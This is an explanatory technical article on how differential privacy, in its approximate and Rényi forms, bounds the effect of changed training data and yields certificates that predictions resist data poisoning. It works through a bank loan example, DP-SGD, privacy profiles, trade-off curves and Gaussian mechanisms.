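# Rényi and approximate differential privacy as bounds on the effect of changed training data

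## How private training limits the effect of changed data

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised computation can depend on any single record in its input. The idea comes from databases. For example, a hospital can add a little random noise to its published average bill, so that the figure looks much the same whether or not a particular patient is in the table. The same limit can apply to a machine-learning model, because the model is also the output of a computation on records. If the trainer adds the right kind of noise during training, someone with the finished model can infer very little about whether any one record was used.

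The limit also helps protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training records to steer the model. Attackers can try this because much training data comes from the open web or directly from users. If one record can barely affect the outcome of training, a handful of records can have only a limited effect, and that limit can be calculated.

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans to approve or refuse applications, and an attacker can add, remove or alter up to r of the training records. The bank wants to prove that no such attack could change the model's decision on a particular applicant. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the dataset, the training procedure and the prediction rule, so r is the only limit on the attack. The certified radius of that prediction is the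 largest r for which the proof holds.

### Training as a random draw

Nobody can trace how a neural network would have turned out after thousands of training steps on every possible altered dataset. Privacy guarantees avoid this problem by comparing distributions of models instead of individual models. Randomised training on a dataset D returns a model drawn from a distribution M(D), so two runs on the same data give different models. Changing r records replaces M(D) with another distribution M(D′), and a privacy guarantee bounds how much the two can differ without any knowledge of the network's internals. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats training this way, as a random map from datasets to model parameters.

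The prediction is then a vote among the models in M(D), each of which assigns the loan applicant to one class. The bank's answer is the most popular class, which a share p₁ of the models choose, and p₂ is the share that choose a rival class. A single model's answer could change between training runs even without an attacker, but the shares depend only on the dataset.

The exact shares p₁ and p₂ are unknown, so they have to be estimated by training many models and counting their votes. Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 500 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Instead of the raw shares, they used a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂, at 99.9% confidence. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the standard exact binomial bound at that confidence only guarantees that p₁ is at least 0.993. Training this many models takes a lot of computation, and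 Liu and colleagues expect the method to suit only systems that are especially sensitive to attack.

### Which datasets count as neighbours

Differential privacy starts from pairs of datasets, called neighbours, that differ in one record. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) lists three conventions for how neighbours may differ. Under add-or-remove, one dataset is the other with one record added or removed. Under zero-out, a blank record replaces a real one, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed. Under replace-one, any record can replace a real one.

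For the same stated parameters, the replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong as the other two. For example, in a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, deleting one number changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. Under the add-or-remove definition, changing a record counts as one deletion plus one insertion.

A certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing how it counts changes, and papers can be inconsistent about this. Liu and colleagues define the radius r as the size of the symmetric difference between two datasets, which counts an altered record twice. They then describe it as the smallest number of operations, including alterations, which counts an altered record once. Their proof for several records works with added records, so the safe choice is the stricter first definition, under which a radius of 10 covers ten insertions or deletions,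 or five alterations.

The definition of a record is a separate choice. A record can be a single training example or everything that one user contributed. An attacker who uploads twenty examples from one account changes one record under the user-level definition and twenty under the example-level definition.

### Privacy loss and post-processing

Suppose someone sees an output o and wonders which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, define the privacy loss at o as the logarithm of how much likelier o is under one dataset than under the other:

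loss(o) = log ( P[M(D) = o] / P[M(D′) = o] )

For continuous outputs, the loss is calculated from probability densities instead of probabilities. Suppose the output is a number drawn from the normal distribution N(1,1) when a certain record is present and N(0,1) when it is absent. An output of 0.5 is equally likely either way, so the loss is 0. An output of 2 is about 4.5 times as likely with the record present, so the loss is 1.5. An output of −1 is about 4.5 times as likely with the record absent, so the loss is −1.5. The loss is random because the output is random, and under Gaussian noise it is unbounded, though very large losses are very rare. Definitions of privacy differ in how much they specify about the distribution of the loss.

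Differential privacy's guarantee extends to a model's predictions through a property called post-processing. Any further computation on the output of training keeps the guarantee, as long as it does not use the training data again. A prediction about our loan applicant is covered because the models that would refuse the applicant form a set of possible outputs of training, and the guarantee covers every set of outputs.

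People do overlook the condition about not going back to the data. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that tokenizers, batch normalisation (a layer that rescales values using statistics of the current batch) and tuning training settings can each break the guarantee unless the trainer adjusts or accounts for them. The experiments in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* handle batch normalisation by freezing those layers at their pre-training statistics.

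### DP-SGD, step by step

The simplest way to privatise training would be to train normally and add noise to the final parameters. Abadi and colleagues explain why this tends to fail for neural networks: there is usually no useful bound on how much the final parameters depend on one record, and enough noise for the worst case would wreck the model. Their algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, puts the noise into every training step. One step goes like this:

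1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N records enters independently with probability q = L/N, so that L is the expected batch size.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, the vector that points in the direction in which the model's error on that record rises fastest.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C; otherwise leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
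5. Divide by L and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

After T such steps, the trainer releases the model. Without clipping, a gradient can be arbitrarily long, so one unusual record could greatly change the model. Ordinary training often clips too, but it usually only needs to clip the average gradient, whereas private training must clip each record's gradient. Adding or removing a record then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, and the added noise has scale σC. The ratio of the noise scale to that maximum change is σ for any threshold C, which is why privacy calculations use σ (the noise multiplier) and almost never C. Choosing batches at random also helps, because a record outside the batch has no direct influence on that step.

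A decade later, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still uses the recipe's formulas for clipping, noise and update, except that it divides by the actual batch size rather than a constant. This is a minor pitfall when batch sizes are random, because the actual size depends on whether a given record was included. Step 1 has a larger gap between theory and practice. Abadi and colleagues say that in practice they shuffle the data and cut it into groups, but their analysis assumes independent draws, and a proof for one kind of sampling does not automatically hold for the other.

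Each step computes its gradients at the parameters that the earlier noisy steps produced. Using those parameters is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. But each step also uses the training data again, so the privacy loss accumulates over the run. Privacy accounting keeps track of the total.

### The certificate

Suppose the accounting yields an increasing function K such that, for any two datasets D and D′ within r changes of each other and any set S of models,

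P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ K( P[M(D′) ∈ S] )

Liu and colleagues call this an outcomes guarantee. It has to hold in both directions, since either dataset can be D. K depends on the definition of privacy. For approximate differential privacy with parameters ε and δ, K(x) = e^ε·x + δ. For Rényi differential privacy, K(x) is a constant times a power of x.

Now let D be the data that the bank actually holds and D′ any version within r changes of it. Let S be the set of models that vote for the winning class. Their share is p₁ under D and some unknown p₁′ under D′. The guarantee gives p₁ ≤ K(p₁′), and because K is increasing one can undo it: p₁′ ≥ K⁻¹(p₁). For a rival class, use the guarantee the other way round: p₂′ ≤ K(p₂). The winner therefore stays the winner if, for every rival,

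K⁻¹(p₁) > K(p₂)

This is Theorem 10 of Liu and colleagues. It requires the top class's lowest possible share to exceed the highest possible share of any other class.

If K(x) = 2x, no probability can more than double. With a vote of 85 to 15, the winner keeps at least 42.5% and the rival reaches at most 30%, so the prediction is safe. With a vote of 78 to 22, the winner may fall to 39% and the rival may rise to 44%, so the condition fails.

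In that second case, though, the prediction is safe. With only two classes, a rival that cannot pass 44% leaves the winner at least 56%. The condition missed this because it applied K only to the set of models that vote for the winner. Applying K to the set that votes against the winner gives a second floor, p₁′ ≥ 1 − K(1 − p₁), and one may use whichever floor is higher. The theorem allows this, since it accepts a family of valid functions and a different choice for each side of the inequality, but one has to include the mirrored function in the family. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) gets the second floor without this extra step because it starts from a trade-off function f, where f(a) is the smallest false-negative rate of any test between the two output distributions at false-positive rate a. Its condition is f(1 − p₁) ≥ 1 − f(p₂), with 1 − f in the role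 of K.

The certificate is exact for any value of δ, even though δ is often described as the probability that privacy fails. K already includes δ, which makes the condition harder to meet. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about its own test, which uses the same argument for changed pixels in a test image rather than changed training records. The certificate can still be wrong if p₁ and p₂ are badly estimated from a finite number of models, a risk the trainer chooses separately, or if K is wrong. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* corrects the K that Liu and colleagues computed for several changed records, though Theorem 10 holds for any valid K.

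Voting counts a model that gives "approve" a score of 0.51 the same as one that gives it 0.99. The alternative is to average the scores and predict the class with the highest average. The same certificate works if the scores lie between 0 and 1. The average of such a score A equals the area under the curve of P[A > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. For every threshold t, K bounds the probability of the set of models whose score exceeds t. Averaging these bounds over t gives a bound on the average score. When K is a straight line, Lecuyer and colleagues show that the average score under D is at most e^ε times the average under D′, plus δ. The Rényi K is concave, so the average of K is never more than K of the average, and the average score under D is therefore at most K of the average under D′.

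### One prediction against the average

An older kind of guarantee limits the attacker's average success. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, study an attacker who tries to minimise a loss, such as the distance between the trained model and a target model, averaged over the randomness of training. If δ is zero and the loss is never negative, changing k records can shrink the average loss by a factor of at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, an attacker must change at least seven records to halve it. If δ is above zero, the protection is weaker, and the theorem no longer rules out an average loss of zero after finitely many changes.

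When the bounded quantity is an average over a test set, the bound can leave individual predictions unprotected. If the bank has 10,000 applicants, a guarantee that error rises by no more than a tenth of a percentage point still lets the attacker flip ten decisions and choose whose. The bank needs a guarantee about one named applicant. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the term *pointwise* for this kind of guarantee against changes to training labels. Rosenfeld (2020) notes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that the certificate shows the prediction is constant, not that it is correct: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways".

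The two kinds of guarantee differ less mathematically than in practice. Let the cost be 1 when a model approves the applicant and 0 when it refuses. The average cost is then the share of models that vote to approve, and the theorem of Ma and colleagues becomes the outcomes guarantee with K(x) = e^(kε)·x. Liu and colleagues added the comparison between the winner and its rivals, and a better K.

### Tight for what?

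A bound is tight if nobody can improve it using the same information about the mechanism. A bound that is tight for one mechanism uses everything about that mechanism, such as that its noise is Gaussian with scale σ. A bound that is tight for all mechanisms with the stated parameters uses only those parameters, and some mechanism with those parameters attains it. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this second kind in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*. For every point on their bound, they construct a mechanism that meets the bound at exactly that point, using a version of randomised response, which reports a bit and sometimes flips it.

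A bound can be tight over all mechanisms that satisfy a given (ε, δ) pair and still be very loose for the bank's DP-SGD run. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a worst case in which a mechanism, with probability δ, emits an output that reveals a record's presence with certainty. Gaussian noise never does this, but it can satisfy the same pair, and any conclusion drawn from the pair alone must also hold for the worst-case mechanism.

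The phrase "black-box" also has two meanings. For Riess and colleagues, the whole mechanism is the black box, and only its Rényi bounds are known. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the phrase for its DP-SGD certificate, where the network and its gradients are unknown but the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps are known. In the vocabulary above, the second case is tightness for one particular mechanism.

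The strength of a certificate therefore depends on the privacy accounting. The bank trains its models once and counts the votes once, so the choice of accounting method affects K but not p₁ or p₂. Abadi and colleagues give an example with σ = 4, batches of 1% of the data, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001. Two valid methods give different values of ε for this run. The best general-purpose rule of the time for adding up (ε, δ) pairs gives ε ≈ 9.34, while their own method, which tracks the moments of the privacy loss, gives ε ≈ 1.26.

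The two-class certificate for one added or removed record requires the rival's share of the vote to stay below one half after the change. With ε ≈ 1.26, the prediction is safe if the rival holds up to about 14% of the vote before the change. With ε ≈ 9.34, that limit falls to about 0.004%. A thousand unanimous models are enough to certify the applicant under the better accounting, which gives the smaller ε, but the worse accounting would require more than 150,000 to certify the same answer.

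## Approximate differential privacy: one pair or a whole curve

The values ε ≈ 9.34 and ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run both came with δ = 0.00001. Each ε is half of a pair, and such pairs are the most common way to state a privacy guarantee. A mechanism (the field's word for any randomised computation on a dataset, including training) is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

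P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε·P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This is called pure differential privacy when δ is zero and approximate differential privacy when δ is above zero. The parameter ε is fairly easy to understand because it caps the factor by which a probability can grow, but δ is harder because very different mechanisms can have the same δ.

### Two mechanisms with the same pair

Deep Partition Aggregation is a defence against poisoning that splits the training data into N parts and trains one model on each. Suppose the bank uses 100 parts and answers each query with one of the 100 models, picked at random. A changed record affects only one part, so with probability 1% the bank picks a model that the attacker could have influenced in any way, and otherwise it picks a model trained without the record. This ensemble satisfies ε = 0 with δ = 0.01. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual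 Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves the general version, in which R changed records give δ = R/N. Any mechanism that satisfies a pair (ε, δ) also satisfies any pair obtained by raising ε or δ, so the ensemble also satisfies (1, 0.01).

Another example is an unreliable alarm meant to reveal whether a certain record is in the dataset. It sounds 9% of the time if the record is there and 3% of the time if it isn't. When it sounds, the privacy loss is log 3 ≈ 1.1, slightly more than 1. The alarm also satisfies (1, 0.01)-differential privacy, because 9% is less than e × 3% + 1% ≈ 9.2%.

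The ensemble occasionally gives the attacker complete control, while the alarm never lets the attacker more than triple the probability of an outcome. An outcome that is impossible on clean data stays impossible under the alarm, but an attacker could make it happen 1% of the time under the ensemble. Someone who knows only the pair (1, 0.01) has to allow for the possibility that the mechanism behaves like the ensemble.

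The privacy loss can exceed ε with probability greater than δ, although people often paraphrase δ as that probability. In the alarm example, the loss exceeds ε = 1 on 9% of runs, while δ is only 1%. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) uses the name probabilistic differential privacy for the condition that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This condition implies (ε, δ)-DP, but a mechanism can be (ε, δ)-DP without meeting it. Even specialists conflate the two. A comparison table in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, by Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), gives the probabilistic condition as the meaning of (ε, δ)-DP.

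The mix-up reduces accuracy. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, point out that the classical rule for how much Gaussian noise to add relies on the stronger condition and an approximation. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the classical rule requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 times the largest change that one record can cause, while the exact rule requires about 3.7 times. In their experiments, the exact rule reduces the noise variance by at least a third.

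### What a pair implies about one probability

Let p be the probability of some set of models under D, such as the models that would approve our applicant. For any neighbour D′, the pair limits the new probability to the range

e^(−ε)·(p − δ) to e^ε·p + δ

These limits are K⁻¹(p) and K(p) from the certificate. Applying the privacy guarantee to the set of models that would refuse the applicant gives a second lower limit, 1 − e^ε·(1 − p) − δ, and a second upper limit, 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − p − δ).

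Suppose 90 of the 100 models in the ensemble vote to approve. If one training record changes, the pair (1, 0.01) gives floors of 33% and 72% for the approving share, so the share must stay above 72%. But the share can't fall below 89%, because one changed record can flip only one model. The pair gives a weaker bound because it leaves out most of what the bank knows about the ensemble.

The bounds give no information for some values of p. The first floor is zero or less whenever p ≤ δ, so the probability of a set of models that rare may fall to zero. The first ceiling passes 1 once p reaches e^(−ε)·(1 − δ), which is 36% for the pair (1, 0.01) and 0.03% when ε = 8. The second ceiling stays below 1 for larger values of p, but it can still be nearly useless. With ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, a probability of 50% may rise to 99.98% or fall to 0.02%.

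### The privacy profile

The ensemble and the alarm differ at other values of ε, so the natural remedy is to record δ for all of them. Fix ε and ask how small δ can be. For two output distributions P and Q, the answer is the hockey-stick divergence,

H(P‖Q) = the largest value, over all sets S, of P[S] − e^ε·Q[S]

The name comes from the graph of max(0, x − e^ε), which runs flat and then turns upwards. The set S that achieves the maximum contains every output whose privacy loss exceeds ε, because outputs with loss below ε would reduce the total. An output with loss L contributes its probability times 1 − e^(ε − L). An output that reveals with certainty which training set was used has infinite loss and counts in full, so the ensemble's 1% counts as 1%. The alarm's loss is only 0.1 above ε = 1, so only about a tenth of its 9% counts, or 0.8%.

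The privacy profile δ(ε) is the largest hockey-stick divergence over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, introduced it as the curve that separates the (ε, δ) pairs a mechanism satisfies from those it doesn't, and they stress that every mechanism has one. The ensemble's profile stays at 0.01 however large ε gets. The alarm's profile falls from 0.06 at ε = 0 to zero at ε ≈ 1.1. The two profiles cross just below ε = 1, so neither mechanism is more private overall. The pair (1, 0.01) describes them near the crossing point, where their profiles are closest.

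### The trade-off function

The same guarantee can also be stated as a guessing game in which someone sees an output and has to decide whether it came from D or D′. A test is a set S of outputs for which the guesser says "D′". Its false-positive rate a is the probability of S under D, and its false-negative rate is the probability under D′ of an output outside S. The trade-off function f, which Lyu and colleagues use in their certificate, gives the smallest false-negative rate at each a. Under perfect privacy the guesser can do no better than chance, so f(a) = 1 − a, and lower curves mean less privacy.

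*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses this to define f-DP. A mechanism is f-DP if, for all neighbouring datasets, the trade-off function of the two output distributions lies on or above f. The paper shows that f can be any convex, continuous, non-increasing function on [0, 1] with f(a) ≤ 1 − a. Since 1 − f takes the place of K, a set of models with probability p under D has probability between f(1 − p) and 1 − f(p) under D′.

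A single pair corresponds to a curve made of straight lines:

f(a) = max{ 0, 1 − δ − e^ε·a, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − a) }

These lines are the ceilings from before, turned upside down.

### Why the two forms hold the same information

Take any test with false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b, and apply the (ε, δ) definition to the outputs for which the guesser says "D". Their probability is 1 − a under D and b under D′, so 1 − a ≤ e^ε·b + δ(ε). Rearranging gives b ≥ e^(−ε)·(1 − δ(ε) − a). This holds for every ε, so the best bound is the largest one:

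f(a) = sup over ε of e^(−ε)·(1 − δ(ε) − a)

For a fixed ε, the right-hand side is a straight line in a. Each pair on the profile gives a line that touches the trade-off curve from below. Since a convex curve is the upper edge of all such lines, the profile determines the whole curve. When neighbours can be swapped, the curve also determines the profile, because δ(ε) is the largest value of 1 − f(a) − e^ε·a over all a.

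The supremum also covers negative values of ε, which give the steep lines at the left end of the curve. If the neighbour relation is symmetric, the profile at −ε follows from the profile at ε, so the non-negative values are enough and each pair gives two mirror-image lines. Dong and colleagues proved the equivalence for the symmetric case, and *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* extended it to one-way relations, such as "one record added".

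### Why nothing beats the whole curve from outside

Suppose 95% of the bank's models approve the applicant. Nobody knows which 5% refuse, because that depends on how the network works. In the worst case, they are the models whose probability grows most when the attacker changes the record.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, identifies that worst case. Among all sets with probability 5% under D, the one with the highest probability under D′ consists of the outputs with the largest ratio of probability under D′ to probability under D. If outputs tie at the cutoff, only part of the tied outputs may be included. The set's probability under D′ is 1 − f(0.05), where f is the trade-off function of the two distributions. The bound is tight because a network could vote in exactly this pattern, and its refusing share would then reach 1 − f(0.05). A better certificate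 therefore requires information about the network itself.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* writes the certificate for any number of classes in terms of the profile. The prediction is safe if

max over ε of e^(−ε)·(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)·(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lower bound for the winner, and the second is one minus the upper bound for the rival. Each maximum is taken over ε separately, whereas a single pair fixes the same ε and δ for both.

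A mechanism may have one trade-off curve for an added record and another for a removed one. A single profile for both cases describes only the largest convex curve that fits under both curves, which can lie strictly below their minimum. Certifying against additions and removals separately, then keeping the weaker result, avoids this loss.

Dong and colleagues also give a more general reason to prefer the curve, based on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If one pair of distributions has a lower trade-off curve than another at every point, then some random post-processing turns the first pair into the second. Any sensible measure of privacy must therefore agree with the ordering of the curves. Dong and colleagues show that single (ε, δ) pairs and Rényi divergences can rank two mechanisms even when post-processing does not rank them.

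### The Gaussian mechanism, exactly

Adding Gaussian noise to a number or a vector is the one case where everything has a closed form. Let μ be the largest change that one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a DP-SGD step that uses every record, μ = 1/σ. The worst case is then telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1) by a single draw, and the trade-off function is

f(a) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ )

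where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Dong and colleagues call any mechanism whose trade-off functions lie on or above this curve μ-GDP, for Gaussian differential privacy. They describe μ ≤ 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ ≥ 6 as promising almost nothing.

Balle and Wang worked out the exact profile:

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε·Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

The first term is the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. The second subtracts e^ε times the probability of the same outputs under the other dataset, which the probabilistic shortcut leaves out. For μ = 1, the profile is 0.383 at ε = 0, 0.127 at ε = 1, 0.021 at 2, 0.0015 at 3 and 0.000047 at 4. At ε = 4, the probability that the loss exceeds ε is about five times δ.

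With δ = 0.00001, a common choice in machine learning, this mechanism has ε ≈ 4.4. The next table compares the implications of that one pair with those of the full curve. The last column gives the pair on the curve that is exact for each row.

| Probability before the change | Highest after, from (4.4, 0.00001) | Highest after, from the full curve | Pair that is exact here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.1% | 1.8% | ε = 2.59, δ = 0.005 |
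| 1% | 81% | 9.2% | ε = 1.83, δ = 0.03 |
| 5% | 98.8% | 26% | ε = 1.14, δ = 0.10 |
| 10% | 98.9% | 39% | ε = 0.78, δ = 0.17 |
| 50% | 99.4% | 84% | ε = 0.50, δ = 0.24 |

The pair (4.4, 0.00001) is correct, but its two lines touch the curve at a probability of about one in two million and at the opposite end, both far from the vote shares on a loan application. In a two-class vote, the full curve certifies the prediction if the rival class starts with up to 15.9% of the vote, while the pair certifies it only if the rival starts below about 0.6%.

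The pair that works best for that two-class question is (0.5, 0.24). A δ of 0.24 would be alarming as a privacy guarantee, because a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset 24% of the time could satisfy it. It is fine as a step in a certificate, because this mechanism is Gaussian and never publishes the dataset. Researchers have good reasons to keep δ tiny when they publish a single pair, but such a pair gives loose bounds on ordinary probabilities.

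Comparing ε across mechanisms can mislead in the same way. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives pure differential privacy with ε = 1 when its scale equals the largest change that one record can cause. The profile that Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi derive for it gives δ(0) ≈ 0.393, so no probability can move by more than 39.3 percentage points. The Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 has a slightly lower limit of 38.3 points, even though its ε is about 4.4.

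### One name for two things

"Approximate DP" can mean a single (ε, δ) guarantee or the full profile, which is a collection of such guarantees. Much of the disagreement about which definition is tighter comes from this ambiguity. Two claims can both be true of the same training run because they usually concern different meanings of the term. The claim that Rényi accounting is tighter than approximate DP is usually about one pair, or about rules for adding up pairs over many training steps. The claim that Rényi bounds lose information when converted to approximate DP is about the profile.

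The literature doesn't always distinguish a single approximate DP guarantee from the whole curve. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* criticises earlier work for using approximate DP as a "coarse characterization", while its own method uses the whole profile of approximate DP guarantees. The two are consistent, but they could easily seem contradictory to a reader who doesn't realise that "approximate DP" can refer to either one pair or the whole curve.

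### The argument over what to report

A bank that trains its own models can compute the full curve and doesn't need to summarise it. The choice between reporting one (ε, δ) pair and the full curve matters when somebody else has to rely on the guarantee. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that the field should stop reporting ε at a fixed δ as its main number.

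Their main example is an image classifier that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker trying to tell whether a certain record was in the training data accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, the full curve shows that they can detect at most 61% of the records that were there, while the pair alone gives a limit of 99.95%. They also show that values of ε at different δ are not comparable. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

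They propose computing the curve numerically, finding the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies entirely below it, and publishing that μ. They measure how much this loses by regret, which is how far the true curve would have to move down and to the left to fit under the reported one. For the image classifier, the regret was 21.7% for a single (ε, δ) pair, 20.8% for Rényi bounds at all orders, and 0.1% for μ.

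Part of the pair's poor score comes from fixing δ at 0.00001. The pair ε = 0, δ = 0.57 describes the same classifier with a regret of only about 6%, although nobody would want to publish that pair. The comparison is still fair as a criticism of current practice, which is how Gomez and colleagues intended it.

Gomez and colleagues' procedure for calculating μ gives a valid bound for any number of training steps, although some readers believe that Gaussian DP holds only approximately, in the limit of many steps. That was true of the way earlier papers calculated μ, which could overstate privacy. Gomez and colleagues also argue that μ is a valid bound whatever its regret is, so any two values of μ can be compared, whereas an ε means little without its δ. This is their reply to the objection that μ plus its regret is just another two-number guarantee.

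The more serious limit is that some mechanisms don't look Gaussian. Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb for DP-SGD is that regret stays below 1% with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps, but for randomised response it is 5.8%. The partition ensemble has no finite μ, because it sometimes leaks everything and Gaussian noise never does. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (Pandey, Maleki and Kulkarni, 2025) proves that long sequences of very private steps need not approach a Gaussian curve either. Some approach a Poisson curve, which matters for counts and for data about networks of people. When the Gaussian fit is poor, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the curve itself or the tightest guarantee available.

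If μ does become the standard, people will need to know what a good value is. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, suggest μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious equivalent of a pure-DP budget ε, or ε/3 where rare events don't matter. They chose these ratios by matching how well an attacker could do at low false-positive rates. The rule helps in setting a budget, but it doesn't convert one guarantee into another. By a formula in Gomez and colleagues, a mechanism known only to satisfy pure DP with ε = 1 is guaranteed to be Gaussian DP with μ ≈ 1.23, about six times the 0.2 that the ε/5 rule gives.

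## Rényi differential privacy and how it differs

The full curve can be awkward to calculate over thousands of training steps. Rényi differential privacy (RDP) is a compromise between the curve and a single (ε, δ) pair. It limits an average of the privacy loss that gives extra weight to large losses. The order, α, sets how much extra.

### An exponential average of the privacy loss

Let P and Q be the distributions of models that training produces on two neighbouring datasets. Draw a model from P and let L = log(P/Q) be its privacy loss. For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

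D_α(P‖Q) = log E[ e^((α − 1)·L) ] / (α − 1)

If the loss always has the same value, the divergence equals that value at every order α. Otherwise the divergence lies between the average loss and the largest loss, and it moves towards the largest as α grows.

The unreliable alarm sounds 9% of the time with the record and 3% without it. With the record present, the loss is about 1.10 when the alarm sounds and −0.06 when it stays silent. The average is only 0.04 because the alarm is usually silent. The Rényi divergence is 0.12 at order 2 and 0.83 at order 10, and it approaches 1.10 at very high orders.

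As the order α falls to 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the average privacy loss, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the largest possible loss, and bounding that by ε is equivalent to pure differential privacy. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a bound at one order also holds at every lower order.

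### RDP and zCDP

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) defines privacy as a bound on the Rényi divergence. A mechanism M is (α, ε)-RDP if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ε for all neighbouring datasets D and D′. Post-processing can't increase the divergence, so a guarantee for the model also covers its predictions. This ε is not the ε of an (ε, δ) pair, and it means little unless α is also stated.

The definition also limits what an observer can learn. Someone who sees the output multiplies their odds that the record was present by e^L. Pure differential privacy caps that multiplier at e^ε for every output, while RDP of order 2 caps only its average over outputs from the dataset that contains the record, also at e^ε. A multiplier above 100 can still occur, but with probability at most e^ε/100.

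A mechanism's divergence varies with the order, and its RDP profile is the set of bounds at all orders. Mironov calls this profile a budget curve because the bounds at each order add up over training steps. Software can store bounds at only finitely many orders, but these are usually enough. Mironov ran a mixture of three mechanisms for up to 100 rounds and bounded how much the probability of an event could grow. Thirteen fixed orders gave almost the same bounds as the best order for each case.

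Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a one-parameter version. A mechanism satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, if D_α ≤ ρα at every order above 1. The RDP profile then lies under a straight line, so the privacy loss has tails like a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, and exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). An earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum limited the mean of the loss and its spread around that mean separately. Bun and Steinke found that post-processing can break that version, which would be a serious problem for a certificate about predictions.

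Some mechanisms have finite divergence only up to a certain order. Suppose the output is an exponentially distributed waiting time that averages two seconds with the record present and one second without it. The privacy loss keeps growing as the wait gets longer, and the divergence is infinite from order 2 upwards. Truncated concentrated differential privacy, which *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* describes alongside RDP and zCDP, requires the straight-line bound to hold only below a chosen order.

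### The Gaussian mechanism is a straight line

Let the output be a draw from N(μ,1) with the record present and from N(0,1) without it. The privacy loss at output x is μx − μ²/2. Since x has mean μ and variance 1 when the record is present, the loss is itself normal, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². For a normal variable with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(tX) is e^(tm + t²v/2). Setting t = α − 1 gives

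E[ e^((α − 1)·L) ] = exp( (α − 1)·μ²/2 + (α − 1)²·μ²/2 ) = exp( α(α − 1)·μ²/2 )

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives D_α = αμ²/2. The Gaussian mechanism therefore satisfies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, and the bound is exact at every order. For one DP-SGD step that uses every record, ρ = 1/(2σ²).

Here are the profiles of three mechanisms. The Laplace values come from Mironov's formula.

| Mechanism | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 10 | Order ∞ |
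|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (9% against 3%) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Laplace noise, scale equal to the largest change | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Gaussian noise, μ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | infinite |

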